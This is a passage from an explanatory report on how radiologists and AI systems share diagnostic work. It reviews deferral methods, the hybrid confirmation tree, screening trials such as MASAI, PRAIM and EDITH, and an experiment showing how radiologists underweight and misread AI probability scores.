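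The main test used the past mammograms of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. CoDoC sent deferred cases to ordinary double reading, whose readers did not see the AI output.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favour sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favour specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

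With the specificity setting, CoDoC slightly outperformed double reading on both measures, and the team estimates that it would cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The paper's summary says that false positives fell by 25%, although the specificities in the table imply a drop of about a fifth. With the other setting, CoDoC found more cancers but also raised false alarms from 39 to 49 per 1,000 women without cancer. The study counted the resulting specificity as "non-inferior" because it allowed a margin of five percentage points, which is generous for a screening programme.

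CoDoC also reduced false positives in tuberculosis screening by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule based on the score could have improved results significantly. Such a rule can help only if the score shows where clinicians are likely to do better than the AI.

All of these tests used historical data. They assumed that readers would do equally well if the easy cases were removed from their lists, and nobody had tried this in a clinic. The record would contain human opinions that the AI had not influenced for cases it deferred to readers, but no human opinion of the scan for cases it kept.

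### Later work on deferral

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested deferral on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. Ordinary deferral, which gives each case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, was right 92.0% of the time. The AI alone was equally accurate, and radiologists with AI help were right 92.3% of the time. Adding a third choice, sending the case to a radiologist along with the AI output, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

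The gain is large, but the dataset is small, and the team had to merge the radiologists' answers into a single imaginary reader. A version that was given only the finding in question, such as an enlarged heart, also reached 97.5%. It could not tell patients apart, so it must have learned which findings to give to which reader. A hospital could write such a rule as a short list, which would be easier to check than a second opaque model.

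A person's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) used chest X-rays and simulated radiologists who tired over a working week, and exaggerated the changes to make the methods easier to compare. It reports that ordinary deferral sent cases to the radiologist at an almost constant rate, while a method that tracked the radiologist's accuracy sent fewer cases as that accuracy fell.

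Choosing between a person and a model can also waste information. In one task from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), the right answer depended on two features, but the model had only one and the expert had only the other. Even a perfect deferral rule, which picked the correct answer whenever either of them had it, made errors because sometimes both were wrong. Something similar could happen when a radiologist knows the patient's history and an AI has only the scan.

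### The hybrid confirmation tree

In the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge every case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, derive its accuracy. Let p be the chance that a person is right and q the chance that the AI is right, and assume that their errors are independent. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

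accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

In the first term, the person and the AI are both right. In the second only the AI is wrong, and in the third only the first person is wrong. In both of these cases, the second person settles the disagreement correctly. If people are right 80% of the time (p = 0.80) and the AI 85% (q = 0.85), the terms are 0.680, 0.096 and 0.136, so the tree is right 91.2% of the time. The person and the AI disagree with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is 0.12 + 0.17, so 29% of cases need a tiebreaker.

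A majority vote of three people would be right 89.6% of the time. Even if the third person voted only when the first two disagreed, this method would take an average of 2.32 human judgments per case, compared with 1.29 for the tree.

Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic, because a faint tumour is hard for everybody to detect. Berger and colleagues measure how much errors overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as chance would predict from their accuracy and 1 if they always agree. Suppose kappa is 0.5 between the two people and 0.3 between the first person and the AI, while everyone's overall accuracy stays the same. When the first person is wrong, the second is then right only 40% of the time instead of 80%, and the AI 63% of the time instead of 85%. With these values, Berger and colleagues' formula for correlated errors gives much lower figures.

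| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Majority vote of three people | 89.6% | 82.4% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 91.2% | 84.3% |
| Cases needing a tiebreaker | 29% | 20% |

The tree still beats the three people but is now slightly worse than the AI alone. Berger and colleagues found the same pattern in six sets of real decisions, on skin cancer, deepfake videos, forecasting and criminal rearrest. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the AI alone in every dataset. On accuracy alone, these data support using the AI without people, so the case for the tree depends on wanting a person to take part in every decision.

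### The tree compared with AI advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the group, compares the tree with the more common arrangement, in which one person decides after seeing the AI's answer. It draws on ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Four are medical (two on skin cancer and two on growths in the bowel), and none is from radiology. The researchers built the tree afterwards by pairing the answers of people who had worked without AI.

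The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval of 3.73 to 5.27. In the four medical datasets, the gains ranged from 1.1 to 4.7 points, and two of the intervals included zero.

Most of the gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In those cases, the second person, judging the case afresh, agreed with the AI 71% of the time, whereas people who saw correct advice that contradicted their own answer adopted it only 34% of the time.

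When the AI was wrong, the tree did worse than AI advice. People who started with the right answer and then saw the AI's advice kept their answer 80% of the time, so their reluctance to change their minds protected them. In the tree, the first person's correct answer became the final decision only if the second person supported it. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people as well, and the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time.

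The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than AI advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. If those two differences stayed the same, the losses would outweigh the gains once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%. A hospital whose AI had started to fail on images from a new scanner would therefore lose part of the benefit, and on the affected scans the tree could be less accurate than advice.

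The tree's advantage over AI advice also depends on how much the errors overlap. With the adoption rates above, the formula for AI advice in *Beyond AI advice* gives an accuracy of 83.4% in the earlier example with independent errors, 7.8 points below the tree. With the correlated errors, it gives 82.8%, only 1.5 points below the tree.

Adding explanations to the AI's advice did not usually make it as accurate as the tree, which was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in 2 and worse in 3. All three losses were in spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers. Among dermatologists, explained advice was no better than unexplained advice, and the tree was about 3 percentage points more accurate.

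The comparison slightly favours the tree, because the tree uses more human work. Across the ten datasets, 20% to 49% of cases in the tree needed a second person, while AI advice always used only one person. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people to break ties. In their analysis, people of average skill did 9.7 points better in the tree than with AI advice if a high performer broke the ties, but 3.3 points worse if a low performer did.

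The tree leaves a clear record of one answer from the AI and one or two from people, all given independently. In their earlier paper, Berger and colleagues argue that the design guarantees accountability because at least one person approves every final decision. But that person has only given the same answer as the AI and has not checked its work. When the first person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody else looks at the case. In the worked example, this happens in 3% of cases if errors are independent and about 7% if they are correlated.

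## What has happened where screening programmes share reading with AI?

The tests of CoDoC and the hybrid confirmation tree used past cases, but breast screening programmes in Sweden and Germany have let AI influence the care of several hundred thousand women. Britain began a larger trial in November 2026. A German company now has European certification for software that clears some mammograms without a human reader.

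### The Swedish trial

The Swedish MASAI trial gives the strongest evidence because it was randomised. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading without AI. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the comparison group 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

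The AI was a commercial product called Transpara, which scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas. Because MASAI changed both the number of readers and the information they had, its results don't show the effect of each change separately.

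| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, which also gives the 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload. By rough arithmetic, that cut means close to nine in ten mammograms had a single reader. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, staff recalled 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the comparison group, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both.

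The main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could easily explain the difference. The team aimed to show only that AI-supported reading was not much worse. They had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the result just met that standard. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues reported these counts as descriptive, without testing the differences statistically.

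The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation because finding more cancers raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Interval cancers count as misses, so the AI group's sensitivity was 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. With the AI group's detection rate and the comparison group's interval cancer rate, sensitivity would have been about 78%, so roughly two thirds of the gain came from extra detections.

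In a group of this size, the rates amount to about 75 extra cancers found at screening and about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 64 or so may be cancers that the next screening round would have caught, in which case the women gained earlier treatment. Some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms. The expert panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But small invasive cancers can also grow slowly, so these features don't rule out overdiagnosis. If the AI mostly found cancers early, the AI group should have fewer cancers at its next screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Medical Dialogues that later rounds and cost-effectiveness still need study (*AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*).

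MASAI's results also come from a single version of the software, Transpara 1.7. On Norwegian mammograms, that version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, finding the remaining 12.9% or 6.5% would have depended on a single reader. An update can therefore change which women get two readers even if the written rule stays the same.

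### The German study

PRAIM followed more women than MASAI, but its radiologists chose when to use the AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Several authors, including Bunk, work for Vara, which makes the AI.

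Two radiologists read each mammogram, as German rules require. Either could use Vara's viewing software or an ordinary viewer without AI. Vara's software did two things:

- It tagged the least suspicious mammograms as "normal" in the radiologist's list of work. This covered 56.7% of all examinations.
- It operated a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these mammograms normal, an alert appeared, marked the suspicious area and asked for a second look.

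Eisemann and colleagues counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used Vara's viewer. For 59% of the women in that group, only one reader used it. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjusted recall rates were 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000, respectively.

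In the unadjusted figures, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the comparison group, an increase of about 8%. They also recalled more women in the AI group (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). More than half of the reported gain in detection, and all of the apparent reduction in recalls, therefore depend on the adjustment.

The adjustment was justified because radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing a viewer. Some read the tagged mammograms quickly in Vara's software and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because Vara's lacked a synchronised zoom. This left more of the likely cancers in the comparison group and made the AI look less useful than it was. The team had not expected this and had to change its planned analysis.

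The new analysis estimated the probability, e, that a given pair of readers would use the AI viewer for a mammogram with a given tag. It weighted each examination in the AI group by 1 − e and each one in the comparison group by e. If a pair used Vara's viewer for 90 of 100 mammograms tagged "normal", those 90 would count 0.1 each and the other 10 would count 0.9 each, so both groups would total 9. The method gives most influence to readers who often used both viewers, and it balances the tags between the groups.

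Weighting can correct only for differences that the researchers measured. Adding the woman's age, breast density and screening history to the weighting left the result unchanged. The team also repeated the analysis with a sham intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. But the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a leftover bias about half the size of the reported benefit remains possible. MASAI did not need such corrections, because radiologists did not influence which group a woman joined.

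PRAIM also raises more concern about overdiagnosis than MASAI. It found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but about 0.6 per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells remain inside the milk ducts and may never spread. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancers. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so it can't show whether the extra detections prevented later cancers.

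### What readers did with the alerts

MASAI and PRAIM compare whole screening pathways, so their detection rates of 6.4 and 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women reflect the combined effect of the AI's sorting, the readers' skill and their response to the software. A pathway can do well even if its readers often dismiss correct warnings, as long as they accept enough of them.

PRAIM's safety-net data partly show how radiologists respond to AI alerts. In the AI group, 3,959 mammograms scored high enough for an alert. Radiologists saw the alert for 2,233 of them, after judging the mammogram normal. They changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though a second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have caught some of them.

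In the other 1,156 cases, radiologists rejected the alert, as the reader did in the invented case. Nobody yet knows how often they were right. Perhaps nearly all of these women were healthy and the radiologists spared them a needless recall. But among women in the British data whom the AI flagged and in whom screening found nothing, 4% had cancer. If the rate was the same here, the radiologists missed about 46 cancers. The published detection rate fits either possibility. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow these women for two to three years to find out.

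The "normal" tags may have influenced readers too. The median reading time was 16 seconds for a tagged mammogram and 30 seconds for one with neither a tag nor an alert. The tags are partly meant to reduce the time spent on easy images, and the tagged images probably were easier. Eisemann and colleagues also suggest that the tags may reduce false alarms through automation bias, since a reader who sees "normal" is less likely to recall the woman. The same bias would be harmful when the tag is wrong. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in mammograms tagged as normal, so they did not always follow the tags, but the study's data don't yet show how many cancers they overlooked.

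Average results help even less with a single missed cancer. About 82 women in MASAI's AI group developed an interval cancer. Each woman went through only one pathway, so the trial cannot show which of the 82 would have been diagnosed earlier under ordinary double reading. If one of them had a score of 7 and therefore one reader, the hospital could defend its rule by citing the results for 105,915 women. It could not explain why her mammogram scored 7, or show that a second radiologist would have seen the cancer. Neither study compared scores given with and without reasons, so their results do not show whether reasons would have helped.

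### The British trial

The UK's EDITH trial could answer some of these questions, but it had no results as of early December 2026. It was due to open in April 2025 (BBC, *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*), but recruitment began in November 2026 at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 planned sites (The New Statesman (Ghana), *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection*, 2026). The trial is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

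The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out the design and gives a slightly lower target of 660,000 women. Chance will assign each clinic day to one of three arms, so all the women who attend on that day will have the same kind of reading unless they opt out:

- In the comparison arm, two people read each mammogram without AI.
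- In one AI arm, a person reads the mammogram and the AI then acts as the second reader.
- In the other AI arm, the AI scores the mammogram before anyone reads it. One person reads it if the score is low and two if it is high, and they know the AI's result.

If the opinions differ, human arbitrators decide. In the arm where the AI scores first, a mammogram with a very high score goes to arbitration even if both readers think it is normal. Under that rule, the radiologist in the invented case could not have dismissed a very high score by herself. In the arm where the AI reads second, the first reader's opinion will be independent of the AI's.

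The researchers regard detecting one extra cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. Sian Taylor-Phillips, who co-leads the trial, has said the technology must not lead to unnecessary recalls and that the team wants to avoid overdiagnosis. Each centre will use one AI product, chosen at random from those approved, so the trial will depend less on a single company than MASAI or PRAIM did.

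EDITH will also study how readers behave, including the effects of their experience, the time they have spent reading and the AI's threshold. The team will count interval cancers over three years, the usual gap between British screenings. Together, these records could show how often readers who overruled the AI were right, but enrolment is due to run until November 2028 and the first analysis will come before the interval cancers are known.

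### Scans that no person reads

In all three studies, at least one person reads every mammogram. In a press release of 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced European certification for a different arrangement, which it calls autonomous triage. If the software classifies an examination as clearly normal, it can report it as normal without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist must read every other examination. The certificate, a class IIb CE mark under the EU Medical Device Regulation, covers organised breast screening.

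Vara's CE mark for AI that clears mammograms without a human reader does not cover women with symptoms or diagnostic work, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026). Vara has not said which notified body, an organisation that assesses devices for CE marking, issued the certificate. The certificate allows Vara to offer this mode across Europe, but national guidelines determine whether a programme may use it, and some forbid it.

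Vara's release cites PRAIM as an important part of the evidence. As The Next Web points out, however, PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, and radiologists read all the mammograms tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read those mammograms, reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while cancer detection would have remained 16.7% higher than in the comparison group.

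In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged "normal", and 20 of them had cancer. Leaving those mammograms unread would have spared 1,885 women a false alarm but missed 20 cancers, at least until symptoms or the next screening revealed them. Across both groups, the AI tagged 45 of the 2,881 detected cancers (1.6%) as normal. A Norwegian study of stored three-dimensional mammograms found a similar trade-off. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), a commentary on that study, reports that AI triage could cut human reading by about 70% but miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

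These percentages are probably too low because they include only cancers that a radiologist found, not those that the AI and both readers missed. PRAIM's follow-up of interval cancers should help to count the missed ones. Like the CoDoC tests, the German calculation assumes that readers would do equally well without the easy cases.

Vara says certification was possible only because of a second system, ATMON, which monitors the AI at each site. It tracks changes in equipment and daily performance, and returns the site to full human reading if the figures move outside set limits. The British threshold problem, in which Google's system would have recalled far too many women, shows why such checks matter. Monitoring can detect a new X-ray machine within days, or a sudden change in the share of mammograms the AI clears just as quickly, but cancers missed on unread mammograms may take months or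 years to appear.

Nash and colleagues considered autonomous reporting of chest X-rays in British hospitals. This is harder than autonomous reporting in breast screening, which looks for one disease in women who mostly have no symptoms. A chest X-ray can show many diseases, and the patient has often come to hospital because something is wrong, so the AI has to rule out much more before it can report the image as normal.

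The risk also depends on the share of X-rays that are abnormal. Suppose an AI detects 99% of abnormal chest X-rays and clears half of the normal ones. If 1% of X-rays are abnormal, about 1 in 5,000 of the cleared images will contain a missed abnormality. If 20% are abnormal, the figure is about 1 in 200. Both shares fall within the range that the rapid review of chest X-rays reported, so a hospital would need to know its own share to judge the risk, and would need a way to learn of the software's mistakes. Screening programmes routinely record interval cancers, but a hospital may never connect a later diagnosis with an X-ray that the software cleared.

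## Do clinicians make good use of an accurate score?

MASAI and PRAIM can't show whether readers gave the AI the right amount of weight, because that requires knowing what a reader would have concluded from the same image without the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues made this comparison in an experiment, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first version 2023, latest version August 2026). They showed radiologists the output of an AI that was more accurate than most of them, and the radiologists' average accuracy did not improve.

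### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past Stanford patients. Most worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for hospitals, and 33 were staff at a Vietnamese hospital group. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's output and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Every radiologist worked under all four combinations.

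The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 academic model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each possible finding, with no marked region or explanation. Before starting, the readers studied 50 examples of its output and had to answer a set of questions correctly. For each patient, they gave their own probability for each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

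In one group, 159 readers saw each patient only once, so they had no earlier reading to remember. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings show how a reader's opinion of an image changes when the AI's output appears.

Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the study used the judgment of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital as the standard. They estimated the probability of each finding for every patient, and a finding counted as present if their average was above 50%. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a hazy area that can mean fluid, pus or blood in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the space between the lungs. By the experts' standard, each was present in roughly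 15% of patients.

### Help and harm cancelled out

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, which was higher than that of 78% of the readers. Ideally combining the AI's output with a reader's unaided opinion would have produced an AUC of 0.88, higher than that of 86% of the readers. The readers therefore had useful information that the AI lacked. Some of it came from the clinical history, which reduced their average error by 4%.

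When readers saw the AI's output, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their error hardly changed. Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the distance between a reader's probability and the experts' verdict, counting "present" as 1 and "absent" as 0. Average error was 0.226 when readers had only the X-ray. With the AI's output it was 0.003 higher, a difference well within chance, and readings took about 4% longer. Some readers could also earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference.

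This average hides gains and losses of similar size. Readers did better when the AI gave a finding a probability close to zero and worse when it gave a mid-range one. Readers who had been unsure also did better with the AI, while those who had been confident that a finding was absent did worse. For example, a reader who correctly thought a lung was clear might start to doubt that judgment after seeing the AI give a 40% probability of an abnormality.

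Extra information should not worsen the decisions of someone who knows how reliable it is, because she can ignore an uninformative score. The losses therefore suggest that the readers made mistakes when combining the AI's output with their own view.

### How much weight did readers give the AI?

Agarwal and colleagues describe the process with an equation in odds, the form used earlier for the flagged mammogram:

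log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence ratio) + d × log(own odds)

The reader's own odds come from the probability she gives the finding without the AI. The evidence ratio is how many times more likely the AI's output is when the finding is present than when it is absent, which was 15 for the flagged mammogram. The weights b and d measure how strongly she responds to the AI's evidence and to her own. If both are 1 and the ratio is right, the equation is Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a probability. A reader shows automation bias if b is larger than d, and automation neglect if b is smaller.

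The researchers estimated the weights from 11,420 pairs of readings, in which the same radiologist judged the same finding in the same patient with and without the AI. The estimated weight was 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on the radiologist's own.

Suppose a reader thinks a finding has a 20% chance of being present, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The AI's output has an evidence ratio of 6. If the reader gave both full weight, the final odds would be 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. With the estimated weights of 0.26 for the AI's output and 0.88 for the reader's own judgment, the final odds are 6^0.26 × 0.25^0.88, or about 0.47, a probability of 32%.

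The difference could change whether the reader recommends follow-up for the patient. The typical reader in the experiment behaved as if a false alarm were half as bad as a missed finding, which implies recommending follow-up once the probability passes about 33%. This reader would therefore recommend it at 60% but not at 32%. If readers of mammograms weighted a flag in the same way, an evidence ratio of 15 would only double their estimate of the odds of cancer.

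Automation neglect, or giving the AI's evidence too little weight, wastes information, but it can't explain why some readings got worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a reader who makes only this mistake, and gives her own evidence full weight, never makes worse decisions for having seen the AI's. Her judgment shifts in the right direction but not far enough, so if she changes her decision, she changes it to the one perfect reasoning would have produced.

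### Two readings of one image

A second mistake that can make decisions worse is treating the AI's opinion as independent of the reader's own. Both are based on the same X-ray, so they overlap, and a reader who ignores this misjudges what the AI adds. Agarwal and colleagues call this "signal dependence neglect". When both have reacted to the same hazy patch, the reader may count it twice and become too confident. She may also revise her opinion in the wrong direction.

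In an invented example, 15% of patients have a finding. A reader sees a hazy patch and puts the chance at 50%, while the AI gives 30%. Since 30% is twice the usual rate, the AI's output seems to support the finding, with an evidence ratio of about 2.4. If the reader treats it as independent evidence, she raises her estimate, to 56% with the estimated weights.

She should instead compare this patient with others who have a similar patch. The AI usually gives a much higher score when such a patch is a sign of real disease, so a score of 30% is a reason for doubt. If patients whose patch is a sign of disease get that score half as often as patients whose patch is harmless, the correct estimate falls to 33%.

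The readers' behaviour fits this account. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own probabilities on average, though correctly combining the two would have lowered them.

The researchers estimated the correct combination by training a separate program to predict the experts' verdicts from the AI's output and the readers' unaided probabilities. They then sorted the readings by what would happen if a reader treated the AI's evidence as independent. A negative number in the table means that error fell.

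| Update if the reader ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Change with a correct combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too large | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, too large | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighting each change by its share of readings gives an overall change of +0.002, so the improvement in a quarter of the readings offset the damage in the rest. A correct combination would have reduced error by about 0.077, roughly a third. Part of that reduction would probably have come from correcting the readers' badly calibrated probabilities.

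The overlap also affects how to interpret the 0.26. If the AI partly repeats what a reader has already seen, she should discount it somewhat, so a weight below 1 is not wholly a mistake. The researchers also estimated versions of the equation that allow for overlap, but these fit the data less well. In those versions, the weight on the AI's evidence was 0.25 or 0.53, and the weight on the reader's own was about 1.

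The size of the neglect also depends on taking the readers' probabilities literally. When the researchers first adjusted each reader's unaided probabilities to match how often the finding was present, the weights became 0.60 for the AI's evidence and 0.64 for the reader's own. This still counts as automation neglect, but barely. The evidence that readers ignore the overlap is stronger, because the version that assumes this fitted best with or without the adjustment.

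### Should the reader see the AI's output at all?

Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues advise giving most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. When the AI gave a finding a probability near zero, radiologists did better with its output than without it, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI's prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without its output. Radiologists took about as long with the output as without it.

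The researchers worked out the best way to assign cases for airspace opacity, valuing a radiologist's reading at $10 and varying the assumed cost of a missed finding. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI. Compared with having a radiologist read everything unaided, the most accurate assignment leads to fewer costly errors and saves $4.90 per case in radiologists' time.

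If readers combined the evidence correctly, the advice would be to show them the AI's output in many more cases once a miss costs more than $100. The AI would still decide 21% of cases alone when a miss costs $10,000. Better training might therefore make assistance worthwhile, but the experiment didn't test any training.

Sun and colleagues did get a large gain from sending some cases to a radiologist with AI help. Their result does not directly contradict this one, because their rule could choose separately for each type of finding and relied on one imaginary reader. The hybrid confirmation tree avoids the problem differently, by keeping the person's and the AI's opinions separate.

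The calculation treats one finding at a time, but a radiologist has to look for everything in an image. It also assumes, as the CoDoC tests do, that giving people only selected cases would not change how they read them. A radiologist who knows that the AI handles the easy cases might start to expect disease in every image she sees.

### What the result depends on

The experts' consensus can be wrong. If the AI detected a real disease that all five experts missed, the experiment would have counted the AI's output as an error and readers who dismissed it as correct. Breast screening studies can partly avoid this problem by following women to see whether cancers appear later, as the Norwegian researchers did.

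The share of readers the AI beat also depended on the standard. It beat 78% of them when judged against the five experts' verdicts, but 61% when the researchers kept only the cases in which those verdicts were clear. When the other participants' readings set the standard, it beat only 43% to 48%. That standard favours the participants, who may share habits and mistakes, but the AI's superiority is still less certain than the 78% result alone would imply. The results also varied by disease. The AI beat 89% of readers at detecting atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) but 43% at detecting pneumothorax (air in the space around the lung).

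The finding that assistance brought little benefit is more robust. Across the alternative standards, the AI's average effect ranged from reducing error by 0.006 to increasing it by 0.019, both small compared with the usual error of about 0.2.

CheXpert is also an old model. A more accurate AI would provide stronger evidence, so readers who underweighted it would waste more information. But if it gave fewer uncertain scores, readers would see fewer of the scores that misled them. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger. It also showed readers only probabilities, while many commercial products mark a suspicious region on the image.

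A 2026 review of three-dimensional mammography, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, also found no significant improvement on any measure when radiologists, junior or senior, had AI assistance. MASAI did find a benefit in screening, but the AI was also used to decide how many people read each mammogram.

### Which readers benefit?

A hospital might hope to give the AI only to the radiologists it helps. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for ways to identify these radiologists, using data from 140 of those in the experiment and 15 findings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI's effect on error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction for one radiologist to a 1.3-point increase for another. Without the AI, the radiologists' errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so the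 effect was large enough to change some radiologists' rank among their colleagues.

Years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which readers would benefit from the AI. Unaided skill did not predict it either, but it appears to when researchers measure skill and improvement on the same images. A reader who happens to do badly on one set of images will usually do better next time, with or without help, and this rebound then looks like a benefit from the AI. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between poor skill and improvement when they used the same images for both measurements, and no significant link when they used separate images.

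The AI's accuracy mattered more. When its probability was within 20 points of the experts' average, readers' errors fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their errors rose by 17 points. Such large mistakes were rare (371 readings, against about 176,000 in the most accurate group), but readers evidently had trouble recognising them. An AI probability that was too high also did more harm than one too low by the same amount. Experiments can test this weakness more directly by giving readers deliberately wrong advice.

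Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, re-examined the question with data from all 227 radiologists. Across the 15 findings, the radiologists agreed with the experts 90.1% of the time without the AI and 90.6% with it. This measure overstates performance because most findings are absent in most patients. By rough arithmetic, calling every finding absent would have scored about 94%.

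Martin examined readers' skill together with their calibration, meaning how closely their average confidence matched their accuracy. Among equally accurate readers, those with better calibration gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of calibration. Less accurate readers also gained more than equally calibrated readers who were more accurate. Radiologists who know how often they are wrong may be better at judging when to accept help. But these are associations, and neither was significant when Martin analysed a group of 140 readers intended to match Yu and colleagues' sample. They are too weak for a hospital to use in deciding which of its radiologists should see the score.

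### The same problem outside radiology

A meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies, suggests that the difficulty is general. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Both studies report Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

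| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually do better with an AI than without one, but the pair usually does worse than the better of the two working alone. Many studies compare the pair only with unaided people, which can make it look successful even if the AI would have done better by itself. In the 2026 analysis, only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed a comparison between the pair and the better of the two.

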